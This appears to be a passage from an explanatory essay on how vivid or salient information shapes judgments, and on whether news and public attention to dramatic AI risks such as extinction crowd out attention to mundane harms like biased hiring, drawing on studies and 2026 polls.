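When vividness does change a judgment, the obvious explanation is availability. People remember the vivid arguments better, so those arguments have more influence later. Robert Reyes and colleagues reported results in 1980 that fit this account. Vividness did not affect people's immediate judgments, but it did affect the judgments they made after a delay, when they had to rely on memory.

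Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested the link more directly in 1986. They found that vividness affected both the arguments people could recall and the judgments they made, which is consistent with the availability explanation. But when they tested the links with causal modeling, much as Fiske and colleagues had done for salience, they found that the change in memory did not account for the change in judgment.

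Psychologists cite this study in support of different views. *Beyond the Obvious* lists it among the evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight in judgments. The study supports that claim but counts against the usual explanation, which relies on memory. Vivid details may instead affect people as they read, perhaps through emotion.

Blondé and Girandola found larger effects of vividness in experiments where people recalled more of the message, which they took as support for the memory explanation. But only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions had the necessary data. Comparing experiments also can't show what happened within any one of them, because those with better recall probably differed in other ways too, such as message length. Shedler and Manis measured memory and judgment in the same people, so theirs is the better test, though it is a single study.

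### What the pooled experiments show

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further in the direction the message argued for than dull ones did, and intentions 0.39 further. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the vivid message has about a 59% chance of agreeing with it more than a random person who saw the dull one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

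This effect is larger than Taylor and Thompson's review would suggest, but it is probably overestimated. Of the 57 articles that met their criteria, Blondé and Girandola left out 30 because they couldn't get the full text or the numbers they needed. They also excluded any study that reported a nonsignificant result without averages and standard deviations. Researchers who find no significant effect are more likely to omit those numbers, so this rule probably removed more nonsignificant results than significant ones. As a rough illustration, if the 30 missing articles had found no effect on average and each article counted equally, the figure for attitudes would fall from 0.31 to about 0.15.

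A few extreme results also raised the averages. One experiment that compared a personal testimonial with statistics reported an effect on intentions of 2.22 standard deviations, more than five times the average. Without the outliers, the average effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They were still statistically significant, but they were smaller, even though Blondé and Girandola describe their findings as unchanged. In another check, they removed the experiments in which vividness had backfired, which was bound to raise the average.

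There were also signs of publication bias. The smaller experiments clustered on one side of the average, as they would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A formal test for this pattern gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.09. Blondé and Girandola concluded that bias was unlikely because neither was below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test can easily miss real bias in a collection this small.

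Even an accurate average would be a poor predictor of any particular message's effect. Effects on attitudes ranged from −0.46 to 1.82, and researchers had made messages vivid in a dozen ways, including photographs, concrete wording and personal stories. Testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other methods, though only five experiments on intentions used them.

### One vivid story, or a vivid story beside a dull one

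A single vivid story is probably slightly more persuasive, on average, than a dull version of it. The effect may be close to zero, and a story that calls up the wrong images can backfire. The pooled experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they did not test whether a vivid story also makes the danger seem more common. More than half of the attitude experiments were about products and services.

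A vivid story beside a dull one is a different case, because the contrast can make the vivid story salient too. When a newspaper prints a murder report next to an article on heart disease, readers have to divide their attention between the two. The seating experiment gives some reason to expect that the more noticeable item will have more influence. Frey and Eagly's result doesn't settle whether it does, because each of their listeners heard either a vivid message or a dull one, not both.

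The famous-names experiment is closer to this situation because it put memorable and less memorable names in the same list. Four out of five people misjudged which group was larger. Fame is not the same as vividness, but a vivid danger may also seem more common than a dull one when people try to recall examples of both. A good test would give some people a mix of vivid and dull accounts of different dangers, give others only one kind, and ask everyone how common each danger is.

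If salience is what matters, a murder report should attract less attention in a newspaper full of murder reports, because it doesn't stand out. Readers might still overestimate the number of murders, because so many examples come easily to mind.

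## Whether dramatic AI harms crowd out mundane ones

American news outlets publish far more about murder than about heart disease. Because the government records deaths, researchers can measure how far coverage differs from what kills people. For Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu took 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023 and counted the articles about each published by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News's website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. Coverage was much the same across the three outlets, despite their political differences.

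The researchers compared each cause's share of articles with its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, or about 0.0007% of the deaths in the comparison, but received about 12% of the New York Times's coverage, over 18,000 times its share of deaths. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while cancer's was less than a sixth of its share of deaths.

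The terrorism figure is less informative than it looks. When so few people die, a small change in deaths changes the ratio a lot, and 16 more deaths with the same coverage would have halved it. In a methodology note with the same title, Acisu (2025) explains that articles about terrorism in conflicts counted too. A story about an attack abroad could therefore add to the coverage, although its victims were not included in the deaths. This problem doesn't affect the finding that heart disease and cancer are neglected. Acisu also repeated the count with more than 200 American news sources. Cancer got somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall picture was similar.

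Uneven coverage doesn't prove that anyone has misjudged a risk. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper that covered it in proportion to deaths would print the same headline each morning. Readers also prefer stories about identifiable people, and news organizations need readers to survive. Ritchie and colleagues don't think coverage should match deaths exactly, and they say their own publications don't match the scale of the world's problems either.

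Readers go wrong when they treat coverage as a guide to how common a danger is. In a 2024 survey that the researchers cite, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But people who already worry about crime, or who live where there is more of it, may follow crime news more closely. Gallup has better evidence. It has asked Americans 27 times since 1993 whether crime had risen over the past year, and most said yes in 23 of those surveys, although crime fell a lot over the period. People clearly had the wrong impression, though the news may not be the only reason.

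### Counting coverage of AI harms

Some people suspect that dramatic AI harms also crowd out mundane ones. A dramatic harm is a striking event, while a mundane one is common, gradual or spread thinly over many people. Crowding out means that attention to one risk reduces attention to another, so uneven coverage alone is not enough to show it.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents reported in the news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Over time, some themes grew as a share of the coverage, others came and went, and others declined.

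A theme's share of coverage can fall even while the theme gets more attention, so a declining share doesn't by itself show crowding out. Suppose privacy accounts for 20 of 100 incident reports one year and 40 of 300 the next. Its share has fallen from 20% to 13%, but the number of privacy reports has doubled. Something like this has happened to AI incidents as a whole. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The OECD, however, says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

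Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked at which risks journalists write about. They collected English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one. Pooling the counts from all six countries gives these shares:

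| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as job loss | 36% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 19% |
| Misinformation | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on AI | 9% |

American articles made up 64% of the sample, which affects the ranking of the top harms. Socioeconomic harm ranked first only in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use ranked first in the other four countries. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

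Drama alone doesn't explain these figures. Job loss and inequality are mostly gradual, yet they belong to the most covered category, while overreliance on AI, which is also gradual, belongs to the least covered. Politics also affects which harms outlets cover. Among American outlets, 43% of the articles from right-leaning sources covered malicious use and 26% covered socioeconomic harm, while left-leaning sources covered the two about equally.

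The categories mix dramatic and mundane harms. "Safety failures and limitations" includes both an AI system that escapes human control and a chatbot that gives unreliable answers. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets tended to write about loss of control and left-leaning outlets about unreliability, but both kinds of article count toward the same 19%.

### Nothing to divide by

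Neither study can show that coverage of AI is out of proportion to its harms, because that would require a measure of harm independent of coverage. Officials register deaths from heart disease whether or not newspapers report them. By contrast, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds incidents through a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Its incident count therefore depends on news coverage and cannot serve as an independent measure of harm.

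Harms that journalists never hear about would be missing from both numbers, and these harms are probably more often mundane than dramatic. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program may never learn that a program was involved. The OECD acknowledges that the incidents it records are likely only a subset of the total.

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't settle the matter. Deaths can be added together, but there is no agreed way to weigh a lost job against a wrongful arrest or a fake nude photograph. Without one, nobody can say whether 36% of articles is too many or too few for socioeconomic harm.

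### Dramatic is not the same as future

People who argue about distraction usually compare future catastrophes with present harms, and they often assume that the future harms are the dramatic ones. The two distinctions are separate:

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | A deepfake scandal involving a celebrity | A sudden takeover by AI |
| Mundane | Biased screening of job applicants | A slow loss of human control as people hand over more decisions |

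Salience bias would favor dramatic AI harms over quieter ones. A deepfake scandal would get more attention than biased hiring, although both are happening now, and a sudden AI takeover would get more than a gradual loss of control, although both could be disastrous. People who want more attention for present harms and people who worry about gradual loss of control may therefore share the complaint that the news favors dramatic harms.

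### The argument over distraction

In a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", Nature's editors argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from real problems. They added that it helps technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The UK House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes this view and adds the complaint that wealthy people in the global North choose which fears are taken seriously. On this account, warnings about extinction help to justify investments that leave poorer countries with the burdens.

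Others think that extinction is the neglected risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that the availability heuristic leads people to underestimate unprecedented catastrophes, since nobody can remember one. A flood prompts households to buy insurance, but there is no past human extinction to prompt similar caution, so people may never overweight this risk as they do other rare, large losses. Films about robot uprisings complicate this argument because they give people something to picture, though they may also make the danger feel like fiction.

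In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies to the Nature editorial with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price therefore thinks that those who want to set extinction aside carry the heavier burden of proof, since they would need to be extremely confident that it won't happen. One objection is that this rule could forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a terrible outcome with a tiny probability. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

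This reply addresses how much attention extinction deserves, but not whether that attention comes at the expense of other problems. Even a well-deserved warning could push them aside. On that point, Price asks why people shouldn't care about both. Price admits that time and money are limited, but rules for AI will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and decisions made now may restrict later choices. Having separate communities work on each would be less efficient.

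Concern about one danger could also increase concern about the other. A person who reads that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of AI in general, including the program that scores their loan application. If so, the two sides aren't competing for a fixed amount of public concern.

### Testing the claim with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

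In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each one. They realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. They used all three measures in the third.

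The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
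|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests will look significant by luck.

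Six of the seven changes were in the opposite direction from what distraction would predict, though only one of those six was statistically significant. The exception is a 0.42-point drop in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. That drop deserves to be taken seriously, but the third experiment was larger and didn't find one. One possible reason is that half of the people in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American.

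The third experiment was also precise enough to show that any distraction was very small among Americans who read a handful of headlines. The 95% margins of error, calculated here from the unadjusted p-values, rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point measures.

People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the question asked how significant each would be if it happened. The scale stopped at 10, which left them little room to rate extinction as far worse than biased hiring.

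### Where attention has a limit

Rating scales let people be very worried about everything. A participant who gives extinction a 9 can still give job loss a 9, so the experiments could detect a loss of concern but did not force anyone to choose between risks. Newspapers and legislatures do have to choose, because front-page space and days in session are limited. An editor who runs a story about rogue AI has to leave out another story, even if neither the editor nor the readers care any less about its subject. The experiments did not measure news space, budgets or laws.

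They also tested one brief exposure, while the distraction argument is about months or years of coverage. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Each group also read only one kind of headline, so stories about extinction never competed with stories about biased hiring. Taylor and Thompson suspected the same weakness in the vividness experiments. A more direct test would give people a page with both kinds of story and too little time to read it all, then ask what they remembered and which problem they would spend money on.

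The experiments compared future harms with present ones, not dramatic harms with mundane ones. Hoes and Gilardi count deepfake pornography, a dramatic harm, among the immediate dangers of AI. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether deepfake scandals draw attention away from quieter present harms.

### Public concern in 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after warnings about rogue AI agents, which allowed something closer to a real-world test of the distraction argument. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share had changed little since March, though it should have fallen if fear about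 human survival had crowded out everyday worries. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Over a longer period, concerns about AI ending humanity and about AI reducing jobs have risen together. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026), asking about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year.

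These trends are evidence against a strong version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction makes people stop caring about their jobs. A weaker version could still be true, because worry about jobs might have risen even faster without the talk of extinction. Pew also ran its survey in June, before the surge. And concern didn't rise among conservatives, as it should have if coverage were all that mattered, so political loyalties probably affect how people respond to the same warnings.

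Polls that ask different questions are risky to compare. Around March, a YouGov survey found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear nearly doubled in six months, because YouGov asked about technology in general and whether it *will* end humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race.

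*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though the wording changed the numbers a good deal. In one survey that offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it.

Rankings can also mislead because a risk can drop in them without anyone fearing it less, if people come to fear something else more. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. On its own, that result doesn't show that fear of AI has crowded out fear of climate change.

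In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Most people evidently see no conflict between the two. But a government with limited money and staff may still have to decide which to do first, and a poll that lets people call both a priority doesn't show which they would choose.
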